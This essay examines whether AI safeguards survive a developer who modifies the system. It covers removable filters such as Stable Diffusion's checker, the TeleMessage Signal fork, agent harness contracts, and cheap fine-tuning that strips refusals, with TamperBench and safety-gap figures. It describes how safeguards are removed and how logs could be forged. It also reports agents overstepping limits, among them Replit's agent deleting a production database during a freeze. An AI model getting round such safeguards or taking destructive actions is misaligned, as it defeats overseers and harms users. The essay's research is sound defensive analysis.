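# Whether AI safeguards built on architecture, interfaces or legal terms survive a developer who modifies the system

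## What it means for a safeguard to survive a change

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from doing some particular thing. Its aim can be stated as a safety property, a statement about what the system will not do, such as "it gives no help with making pathogens". Developers can train the model to refuse, or add an external filter, separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. They can also keep the model on their own servers and cut off customers who abuse it, or forbid the abuse in a licence or contract. Governments can forbid it by law. Any of these measures may work when the developer finishes the system. Whether the safety property still holds after a later change depends on which measure it relied on and who makes the change.

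Suppose a company has built a chat model and trained it to refuse questions about growing dangerous viruses. Various people could undo those refusals. The company's engineers could retrain the model for a customer who objects to them. A software firm that rents the model could give it new standing instructions for use in a product. If the company has published the model, a university group could download it and train it further on medical papers, and so could someone who wants to cause harm. The company that built the system and set its limits is the original developer. Anyone who later changes the system is a modifying developer, including the original developer when it revises its own product.

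How much a developer can change a model depends above all on access to its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. A company can open a private model later, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that released weights "cannot be recalled".

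A company that keeps its model's weights private usually sells hosted access, which lets customers use the model while it stays on the provider's servers. Customers' software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), and the API contract is the specification both sides are meant to follow, whether or not the server enforces it. A fork is a separate version of a program or model, made by copying and changing the original. A licence sets the terms on which others may use or copy a work, and a use restriction is a term in a licence or contract that forbids certain uses.

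### Misbehaviour, attack and modification

A safety property can fail because the model misbehaves, because an outside user attacks it, or because the owner edits the system. The owner here is whoever controls the running copy, so the owner of a downloaded model is the person who downloaded it.

Good results against misbehaviour and jailbreaks are no evidence of how well a safeguard will work against its owner. A model misbehaves when training has left it with habits or aims that its developer did not intend. An outside user might attack it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. In both cases the owner wants the safeguard to work, repairs it when it breaks and pays for its upkeep. An owner who wants the forbidden output has no reason to do any of this and can switch the safeguard off, so a filter that used to catch nearly every virus recipe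 then catches none.

This last danger also applies to closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that some providers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which customers can use to weaken a model's refusals without ever holding the weights. It concludes that limits on downloads do not fix the more fundamental weakness. That is right about trained refusals but less convincing about the system as a whole, since a provider that sells fine-tuning still has its filters, its usage records and the power to close an account. Tse and colleagues accept that the contrast between open and closed models "is less clean in practice", but they also list monitoring, rate limits and account bans as measures available to a provider but not to a publisher of weights.

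A developer can also weaken a safeguard without meaning any harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model to a harmless task and weakens its refusals without noticing. The university group with its medical papers could do this.

### Two precedents from computer security

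Computer security faced the insider problem half a century ago. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users. That did not protect against what Anderson called the malicious user, someone authorised to use the system who could write programs and might use them to alter the operating system and suspend its controls.

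Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, a checking mechanism compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do, and lets it through or blocks it. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can run without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
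- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This resembled a reference monitor, but the machine did not always invoke it, because programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either. It had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

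A language model's trained refusals do badly by the same standard. They are encoded in billions of weights that nobody can inspect for completeness, and anyone with the weights can alter them. A filter published alongside open weights may be small and easy to verify, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it. A filter on a provider's server, however, can in principle meet all three requirements as far as customers are concerned.

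It cannot meet them as far as the provider is concerned, and Anderson saw an equivalent problem in operating systems, where whoever built or maintained the system could leave a "trap door", a hidden way to turn the controls off. The study offered no mechanism against this. It recommended gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having fully cleared people write them in a secure environment, which is a rule about staff. The study also assumed that the machine's physical security was handled separately, but with a downloaded model the machine is in the modifying developer's own office.

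The other precedent is a familiar design error. *CWE-602*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a server that relies on the client, the program on the user's side, to carry out checks meant to protect the server. In the entry's example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change a user's address. The client is supposed to send the address change only after a successful login, but the server does not check that the login happened. Someone who edits the client can therefore skip the login and change another person's address. MITRE advises repeating every such check on the server. Checks in the client can still provide helpful error messages and early warning of tampering, since a request that an unmodified client would have blocked suggests that someone has altered theirs.

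Engineers have long known about this mistake and still make it. One public database, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, links 285 recorded vulnerabilities to its entry for this weakness, and MITRE cites a 2022 study of industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which had left authentication to the client. The remedy is to repeat the checks on a server, which a provider of hosted AI access can do. This is impossible with an open-weight model, because everything is on the client's side.

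### Code and law as regulators

In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the constraints of the world as one finds it. On a computer network, the architecture is software. In a later magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argues that code determines how much privacy people have online and how easily others can censor them. He warns against relying on code for these protections, because "the code is not fixed" and the people who write it choose what it does.

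Law constrains people through the threat of a penalty, which only counts if somebody notices the breach, brings a case and wins it. Code acts at once on everyone who runs it, without any of these steps. *Regulation by Software*, a later law-review article, credits Lessig with the insight that software can constrain behaviour as effectively as law can. That holds only for people who cannot replace the software.

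*The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999) discusses replacement by distinguishing two kinds of standard. A coordinating standard, such as driving on the right, makes an activity possible, and hardly anyone wants to depart from it. A regulating standard, such as a speed limit, restrains people within the activity, and some of them will always want to get around it. A safety property is a regulating standard. When software imposes such a standard, users can find and replace the part that restrains them if the source code is open, but they have trouble even finding it if the code is closed.

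Lessig illustrates this with the browser company Netscape. The French government asked Netscape for a version of SSL, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, that the government could decrypt. Netscape reportedly answered that there was little it could do. It had opened its browser's source code, so users could have replaced any French version with the ordinary one. SSL was also an open standard that Netscape did not control. Lessig adds in a footnote that closed programs let outsiders connect through APIs but not modify those APIs. Providers of hosted models rely on the same fact today.

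Lessig welcomed this weakness of open code as a check on state power, particularly surveillance and censorship. But users can remove a rule whatever its merits, so a user who can remove a government's back door can also remove a refusal to discuss pathogens. Lessig claimed only that open code makes one route to regulation harder, and he thought that digital certificates proving who someone is could restore much of a government's power even over open software. Licences can also protect the freedom to modify software. The GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, gives every recipient the right to modify the program, provided that any altered versions they pass on carry the same terms.

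### Robustness at a budget

Someone with enough money and time can break almost any technical safeguard, so calling one "robust" without stating a budget is not very informative. A safety property is robust at budget B if it survives every change that costs at most B and leaves the system useful. Let c* be the cost of the cheapest change that breaks the property but leaves the system useful. The property is then robust at every budget below c* and at no budget of c* or more.

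The condition about usefulness is needed because anyone can stop a model from refusing by scrambling its weights until it produces gibberish, and nobody needs protection from the result. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In their main comparison, they allowed a relative loss of at most 10% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped the limit, some models scored as more harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have been of little practical help.

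The word "every" makes robustness easy to refute and very hard to establish. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pairing, and found at least one that worked on every model. One success is enough to set an upper bound on c*. A run of failures would have proved much less, because a tenth method might have worked. Anderson made the same point about the "tiger teams" that the government paid to break into its own computers, writing that if a team failed to get in, the system's security was still unknown.

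Showing that a property is robust requires a lower bound on c*. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a bound would require for fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard in the weights while keeping the model useful. The paper defines an attack by the weights the attacker trains, the algorithm and the step size. It then defines τ as the number of training updates needed for the model's average error on the attacker's data to fall to a chosen threshold ε. A certificate of tamper resistance is a number, computed from some measurable feature of the released model, that is no greater than τ for any attack in a stated family. The definition can also include a limit on how much usefulness the model loses. Because τ is measured in updates, not dollars, any preparation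 before training has to be counted separately. Fine-tuning is also only one way to change a model, so resistance to it is necessary but not sufficient for general tamper resistance.

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assess the modified models that others could make from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning, but notes that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Developers have been slow to attempt such assessments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release.

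The right budget for a test depends on who might make the change. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who only use ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine and published fine-tuning software; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A property might withstand changes made on a skilled developer's budget but not a professional team's efforts over a few days.

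### When a modification pays

Technical cost is only part of what stands in a modifying developer's way. Computer security has long treated protection as a question of economics: *Protection of Information*, a summary of classic design principles, lists among them the "work factor", the idea that breaking a protection should cost enough to deter intruders. Licences, contracts and laws add a second deterrent. Somebody who weighs the matter up will modify a system when

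g > c + qF

where g is the gain from the modified system, c the technical cost of the change, q the chance of a sanction and F its size. A safeguard in the weights works by raising c. A use restriction leaves c where it was, because the file runs just as well for someone who breaks the licence, and works through q and F alone.

The following numbers are invented. A developer stands to gain $50,000 from a model without its refusals. Removing them costs $100, which is not far-fetched: *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. The licence forbids the change, the chance of a penalty is 1 in 100, and the penalty is $100,000. Then

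c + qF = $100 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,100

and $1,100 stands against $50,000. For the licence to deter this developer without technical help, either the chance of a penalty would have to rise to about one in two, or the penalty at the present odds to about $5 million.

Now suppose better safeguards raise c to $60,000, so that the total is $61,000 and the change no longer pays. The calculation differs for each person, and someone else may stand to gain $200,000, or may care about the cause and not the money. If that person publishes a modified copy, c falls to the cost of a download for everyone else, and the first developer is again comparing $50,000 with an expected penalty of $1,000. Tse and colleagues describe the same sequence, in which a capable team strips the safeguards and ordinary users download the result. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)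 records that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Publishing may expose the publisher to a higher q than private use would, but only if someone can identify the uploader.

The condition assumes that whoever modifies the system weighs the costs and benefits of removing the safeguard. Someone who changes a safeguard without knowing it makes no such comparison, so neither a higher penalty nor a longer licence will deter them. The condition also seems to fit poorly when the original developer makes the change. A company that drops its own filter pays for a little engineering time but faces no penalty under its own licence, because it is the party that would enforce it. Any penalty has to come from someone else, such as a customer with a contract, a regulator or a court.

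## Filters and interface rules in code the developer holds

In a typical external filter, ordinary software sends the user's request to a first check, often a small classifier trained to recognise forbidden subjects. If the request passes, the software sends it to the model. A second check then examines the model's answer, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. The first check should catch a plain request for a virus recipe, and the second is meant to catch dangerous answers to requests that look innocent.

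The filter checks the request before it reaches the model and checks the model's output before it reaches the user. Removing both checks leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it requires no training, no data and no understanding of how the model works. It also preserves the model's abilities, which fine-tuning sometimes weakens. A programmer who has the code can remove the checks in a few minutes.

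Some developers leave a filter out for harmless reasons. Every check adds delay, and every classifier blocks some legitimate requests. A nudity filter, for example, can block anatomical diagrams.

### Stable Diffusion's filter and watermark

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, on 22 August 2022. The code and weights were public, and Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the model would run on most recent consumer hardware. The model was trained on data from the web that included pornography. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the researchers who developed the model, warned that it was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

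The release came with two mechanisms of this kind. A safety checker examined each finished picture and withheld it if it looked explicit, and a second step added an invisible watermark. According to the developers' notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in its index of research software, the checker was meant to make explicit outputs less likely and the watermark was meant to help viewers recognise machine-made images. Both were steps in the reference script, a sample program for running the model, and were not part of the weights.

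Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the checker as "included by default" and said its parameters "can be readily adjusted". It was meant to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". This makes it a convenience for people who would rather not see pornography by accident, but it does nothing for a woman whose face someone else puts on a naked body, because she is not the model's user.

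The checker failed to prevent explicit images even before the official release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, someone reportedly leaked the model on the message board 4chan on 17 August, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch report of 24 August, quoted by Mind Matters (2022). *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022), an essay published on the blog Waxy in the week of the release, described the checker as "easily disabled" and reported that Reddit had banned three forums for explicit Stable Diffusion images two days after the launch. Before the end of August, someone published a tutorial, cited in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), whose title promised to remove the filter in five seconds. The title may exaggerate, but nothing else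 in the record suggests that removing the filter took much longer.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the checker, even when left on, looked for sexual content but ignored violence. They also found that its poor documentation made it hard for other developers to understand or improve.

The watermark was just as optional. A marked picture very probably came from a machine, but an unmarked one could be a photograph or the output of a copy of the software without the marking step. The mark was therefore informative only when the person who made the picture did not want to deceive viewers.

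The consequences lasted for years. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn, described how people were using open image models to produce sexual abuse material involving children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes from several earlier studies that the first-generation Stable Diffusion models (1.x) became the dominant models for making sexual images of people without their consent.

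Stability AI changed its approach within three months. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed explicit pictures from the training data so that the model would have little explicit material to draw on, whatever code surrounded it. The Decoder reported Mostaque's reasoning that an open model could not contain both children and explicit content, so one had to be removed. He probably would not have had to choose if a removable checker could have kept the two apart. Some users objected, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

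*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that people who wanted explicit images found version 2.0 unhelpful and treats this as evidence that filtering the data works. The evidence is suggestive, but version 2.0 also differed from its predecessors in other ways, and these users may have had several reasons to stay with the old version. They could keep using it because its weights were already public. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2024 that version 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, seemingly after the article's writers asked about it. Its disappearance did not affect the copies people already had. The page for version 1.1 is still up and shows 69,003 downloads in one month, although a download count is weak evidence of what people do with the model.

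Developers of open image models now rely less on the detachable checker. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes filtering training data as the first defence and further training to suppress explicit output as the second. It describes adversarial fine-tuning as the appropriate test of both, which some developers carry out. In *Stable Safety*, Stability AI still commits to publishing code and parameters, and it releases its most capable models under a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. Checkers remain available. *DiffGuard* (2024) described the one in Hugging Face's diffusers library as the only open-source option designed specifically for this kind of model. Companies that keep their image models on their own servers can run the checks there.

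### TeleMessage's version of Signal

Someone who removes the filter from an image generator knows that it is gone. But when US officials used a modified version of the messaging app Signal in 2025, the people they messaged did not know the app had been modified.

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the recipients' devices can decrypt a message and the company that relays it cannot read it. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, calls this security "about as good as it gets". The Israeli company TeleMessage made a fork of the app, TM SGNL, for organisations that must keep records of staff conversations. It looked and worked like Signal, but it also captured messages and sent copies to an archive. Lee (2025) explained this in *TM SGNL, the obscure unofficial Signal app Mike Waltz uses*, based on the company's own promotional video.

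Lee's *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* gives the dates on which the affair became public. A photographer took a picture of Mike Waltz using TM SGNL on 1 May 2025, the day he lost his post as national security adviser. The screen showed messages from the vice-president and two other senior officials. Lee published the app's source code on 3 May. A hacker broke into TeleMessage on 4 May, and a second one did so the next day.

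The hacker said the first break-in took 15 to 20 minutes. 404 Media's original report, *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*, said that the hacker had not obtained messages from Waltz or cabinet members. The stolen material included data on US Customs and Border Protection, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and other financial firms. It also showed that the archived chats were not end-to-end encrypted between the app and the customer's archive.

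TeleMessage's owner, the American company Smarsh, denied this. "We do not de-encrypt," one of its executives told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. The denial is hard to believe, because the first hacker obtained the readable contents of some users' messages and group chats. On 6 May Lee published an analysis of the source code, supported by the stolen data, and concluded that TeleMessage could read its customers' conversations. 404 Media later published a transcript of a deleted video in which the company claimed that the app kept Signal's security "intact". Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate, citing the company's marketing claims and the risk to national security.

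All of this happened without anyone breaking Signal's encryption. The safety property, that only the devices in a conversation could read it, depended on what each device did with a message after decrypting it. Even if an official's contact used the ordinary app and its encryption worked perfectly, the official's fork would still copy the contact's words to TeleMessage's server. In a group chat, one member with such a fork is enough to copy everyone's messages. If one Signal user in fifty had an archiving version, a random group of twenty users would have about a one in three chance of including at least one.

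TeleMessage and its customers wanted records, which many organisations have good reasons to keep, and those records required a readable copy of the messages somewhere. They probably did not intend to make the messages easier to steal. But the fork kept Signal's appearance and reputation, along with the company's assurances, even though it no longer ensured that only the people in a conversation could read their messages, which was the basis for that reputation.

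### Contracts between programs

TM SGNL could exchange messages with ordinary Signal because it followed the same rules for sending and receiving them. Such rules are an API contract, which covers only what programs send each other and doesn't restrict what a program does with a message after receiving it.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gave the idea of a contract between programs its best-known form, which he called design by contract. Each routine in a program has preconditions, which the caller must satisfy before using it, and postconditions, which the routine promises to satisfy when it finishes. Take a routine that refunds an amount *a* on an order whose price was *p*:

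- **Precondition:** 0 < *a* ≤ *p*, and nobody has yet refunded the order.
- **Postcondition:** the customer's account has risen by exactly *a*, and the order is marked as refunded.

If the precondition is false, the caller is at fault and the routine is not required to satisfy the postcondition. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the routine has a bug. A programmer can write both conditions as assertions, lines of code that check a condition while the program runs and stop the program if it is false.

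Assertions take time to run, so many programming languages let developers build the finished program without them. The same source code can then produce one program that blocks a $500 refund on a $40 order and another that issues it. The contract is the same in both, and a caller who follows it will never notice the difference. Being able to remove assertions is sensible when they are meant to help colleagues find mistakes during testing, but it makes them a poor defence against the person who decides how to build the program.

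*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software for controlling AI agents, explains why Meyer's scheme needs adjusting when one of the parties is a language model. In ordinary design by contract, the supplier is code whose behaviour people can in principle know. A language model's behaviour is unpredictable, so a precondition on it would be of little use. The contract has to be a postcondition, and whatever checks it must be something "the worker cannot reach". The paper adds that such a monitor checks only the run it observes, not every possible run, and that programmers write the tests by hand, so the monitor itself needs testing.

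### Prompts, tool limits and isolation for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and lets it pursue a goal with tools, which may read files, send emails or make payments. The model uses these tools only indirectly. It writes a structured request, and an ordinary program called an interpreter reads the request and makes the call (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*). Any rule about the agent's conduct can go between the request and the call, where the software can inspect a request before acting on it.

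Operators, the people or companies that run agents, commonly use three kinds of control there. A permission prompt stops the agent until a person approves the next step. A tool limit fixes which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer or the network.

All three interfere with the work, which gives honest operators a reason to loosen them. People who see too many permission prompts stop reading them, and Adam and colleagues point out that a user may not understand what a command does anyway. They also saw an agent running Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and then publish the project. Each step was harmless alone, so a fixed rule could have prevented the leak only by a blunt restriction such as cutting off the network, which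 they expect users would quickly disable.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, try to ask the user only about decisions that matter. They sort an agent's possible actions into four groups: those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need confirmation. Their example is a calendar assistant that moves a work meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers built a formal model of such an assistant and had a program search all sequences of steps up to a certain length. The search soon found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed useful sequences. The result applies only to the model, since the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software. It also assumes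 that the data are correctly labelled, for example as "private".

In each of these designs, whoever writes the rules can rewrite them. Doshi and colleagues present this as a benefit, because autonomy becomes "a configurable choice". Adam and colleagues trust the user and the policy but not the model, and they exclude tampering with the machine or the compiled program. *ADF-EA* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents that operate devices. The system checks that its contracts have consistent identities and versions but treats their correctness as "trusted configuration".

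Adam and colleagues handle one kind of modification. Their design relies on analysing a tool's code in advance, so the user needs to know that the tool's server is running the analysed code and not an altered version. They propose remote attestation, in which one machine proves to another what software it is running. In principle, such a check might have warned a Signal user about a modified app at the other end. Attestation helps when the person at risk does the checking, and Adam and colleagues use it to protect the user from the tool's developer, not to protect anyone from the user.

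### The case for runtime contracts

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious argument for controls of this kind in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper published in August. They argue that training alone cannot make an agent safe and that responsibility should lie with the harness, all the software that connects the model to the world. Their contract has a preventive part, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential part, which requires proof before the harness accepts a task as finished. For example, an agent that reports fixing a bug would have to produce a code change and a passing test run.

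Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether a working harness with several layers would have prevented each one, reduced the damage or made no difference. They concluded that it would have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. The exception was Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, where they attributed the problem mainly to the system's own goals.

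The figure of 40 out of 52 is an opinion about what would have happened, given by people who knew how each incident had ended. Describing a rule that would have stopped a known accident is easier than having that rule in place beforehand without blocking a lot of ordinary work. Ng and colleagues concede part of this, calling the survey evidence of a recurring pattern and not causal proof for each case. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* also acknowledges that its sources lean towards English-language coverage. The opinion is still convincing in some cases, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. A rule requiring human approval for deletions would have stopped it.

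The audit of existing products is on firmer ground, because it records what their makers document. Ng and colleagues examined 12 systems, 11 of them products or tools in use and one a benchmark for testing agents:

| What the system documents | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Records the output of tools | 11 |
| Records changes to files | 9 |
| Keeps a structured log | 7 |
| Accepts a task as finished only with evidence | 2 |

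The two in the last row were GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark. The Copilot gate depends largely on tests that the customer's developers set up, so they decide how strict it is. Undocumented checks would not show up in the audit.

The survey's main limit on the question of modification is that the imagined harness is always switched on and correctly set. A disputed case shows how much depends on correct settings. Press reports linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business to the company's coding agent Kiro, which engineers had reportedly allowed to delete and recreate part of a system. Amazon instead blamed misconfigured access controls. On either account, a person had given the agent broader permissions than it should have had. Ng and colleagues place "malicious deployments", by operators who mean harm, outside the scope of their proposal.

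Their answer to forgery has the same limit. The harness gives each event in its log a fingerprint computed from the event and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1})

Here e_i is the event and H is a standard function whose output changes if anything in its input changes. Altering one entry therefore invalidates every later fingerprint. Ng and colleagues say this makes forging the log as hard as forging the verifier, the program that checks the evidence. An agent with no access to the verifier would find that difficult. An operator who owns both the log and the verifier can produce a new log with consistent fingerprints, and only an outsider who had kept one of the old fingerprints could tell.

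### A limit on refunds

A fixed rule outside the model can still block an action the model attempts, which no amount of training can do. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives the example of a shop whose agent handles refunds under two rules: no refund may exceed the purchase price, and each order gets at most one refund. The agent's environment lets it send network traffic only to a gateway, which checks each request against the rules before passing it on. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the product he describes, but the argument does not depend on the product.

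Refunds can never add up to more than the total price of the shop's orders. A shop with 1,000 orders at $40 each can lose at most $40,000 in refunds, even if instructions hidden in a customer's complaint take over the agent completely. This limit doesn't depend on predicting what the model will write. A classifier that caught 99% of such attacks would give no comparable limit because, as Doshi and colleagues note, a persistent attacker may need only one success.

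The rule limits the size of the loss but doesn't ensure that any particular refund is justified, and a hijacked agent could still refund all 1,000 orders. The rule also needs facts that the agent cannot alter. The purchase price has to come from the shop's own records, because if the gateway relies on the agent to report it, a confused agent can report the wrong price and the refund will go through. Brooker's sample code has a simpler rule that permits refunds below 500. The gateway can check this rule from the request alone, but the rule would not by itself stop the agent from refunding the same order repeatedly.

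If the policy uses the right data, the refund limit holds against the model, customers, employees without access to the settings, and anyone who plants instructions in what the agent reads. The shop's administrator can still raise the limit in the policy, and a developer can bypass it by connecting the agent to the payment system by another route. Amazon runs the gateway, so the shop cannot rewrite that software, but the shop controls the policy.

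The shop will probably leave the limit alone because it protects the shop's own money. The incentives change when a rule protects somebody else. The same policy could forbid an agent to collect strangers' home addresses. The gateway would enforce that rule against the model just as reliably, but an operator who makes money from addresses could quickly delete the rule.

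## Safeguards trained into the model's weights

To remove a trained refusal, a developer has to change the model's weights, because the refusal isn't in a line of code that can be deleted like a filter. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the model ever learned the dangerous material.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers use a far smaller set of examples and graded answers to turn it into an assistant. Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it turns down most requests of that kind.

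By the time a model is trained to refuse, it may have learned from thousands of virology papers. Refusal training changes which answer it gives and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Further training can undo refusals so easily because it only has to teach the model to answer with the virology it has already learned.

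Data filtering, which Stability AI tried with Stable Diffusion 2.0, keeps material on a dangerous subject out of pretraining. Anyone who wants to restore the missing ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take far more data and computing than changing the behavior of a model that already has the ability.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning and refusal training methods within dozens of steps. A step is one update of the weights, usually made after a small batch of examples.

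### Scores before and after tampering

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, scores a model's harmfulness and capability before and after each attempt to tamper with it. For harmfulness, an automatic grader marks the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are. The capability score is the share of 560 MMLU-Pro questions that the model answers correctly. A model's worst-case harmfulness is the highest harmfulness score among the tampered versions that stayed within the 10% limit on lost capability.

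This worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, but a few trials on larger ones also produced high scores. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. A high score can partly reflect how harmful a model was before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct finished at 0.90 but started at 0.64, so it had few safeguards to lose.

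The published results for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct show why both scores are necessary. They cover the ordinary version and versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. One hardening method, CRL, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. Another, TAR, trains the model against simulated attempts to undo the safeguard, adjusting the weights so that those attempts make little progress.

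| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Capability before tampering | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Hardened with CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Hardened with TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL did not reduce the model's capability, but it gave almost no protection against the worst attack. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, or about 14%, but it also lowered the capability score by 0.27, or 60% of the original, before anyone had tampered with the model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of that loss to answers in the wrong format. Without that portion, the loss is still 0.19, or 42% of the original score.

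The 10% rule applies to each version separately. A tampered copy of the ordinary model had to score at least 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 to count, while a tampered copy of the TAR version needed only 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. The 0.76 therefore comes from a much weaker model than the 0.88. Few honest users would choose the TAR version, and a developer who publishes a hardened model wants people to use it.

### The safety gap

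A harmfulness score records whether a model gives a convincing answer, but a convincing answer about pathogens may be wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure willingness and knowledge separately. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and estimate it as

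effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this quantity for a model without its safeguards minus the same quantity for the model as released.

The researchers measured accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. They measured the compliance rate on a separate set of openly harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. To score accuracy, they counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse did not prevent them from measuring its knowledge.

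They tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed. It ranged from around 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both of these models, the calculation gives:

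- for the smallest, 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 before and 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 after, a gap of about 0.5;
- for the largest, 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 before and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 after, a gap of about 0.77.

The two models look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, so testing only the released version would miss the growth in what a developer could obtain by modifying it. The modification was small, since one method used just 51 training examples. A grader rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but a second method, which involved no training, left answer quality about unchanged.

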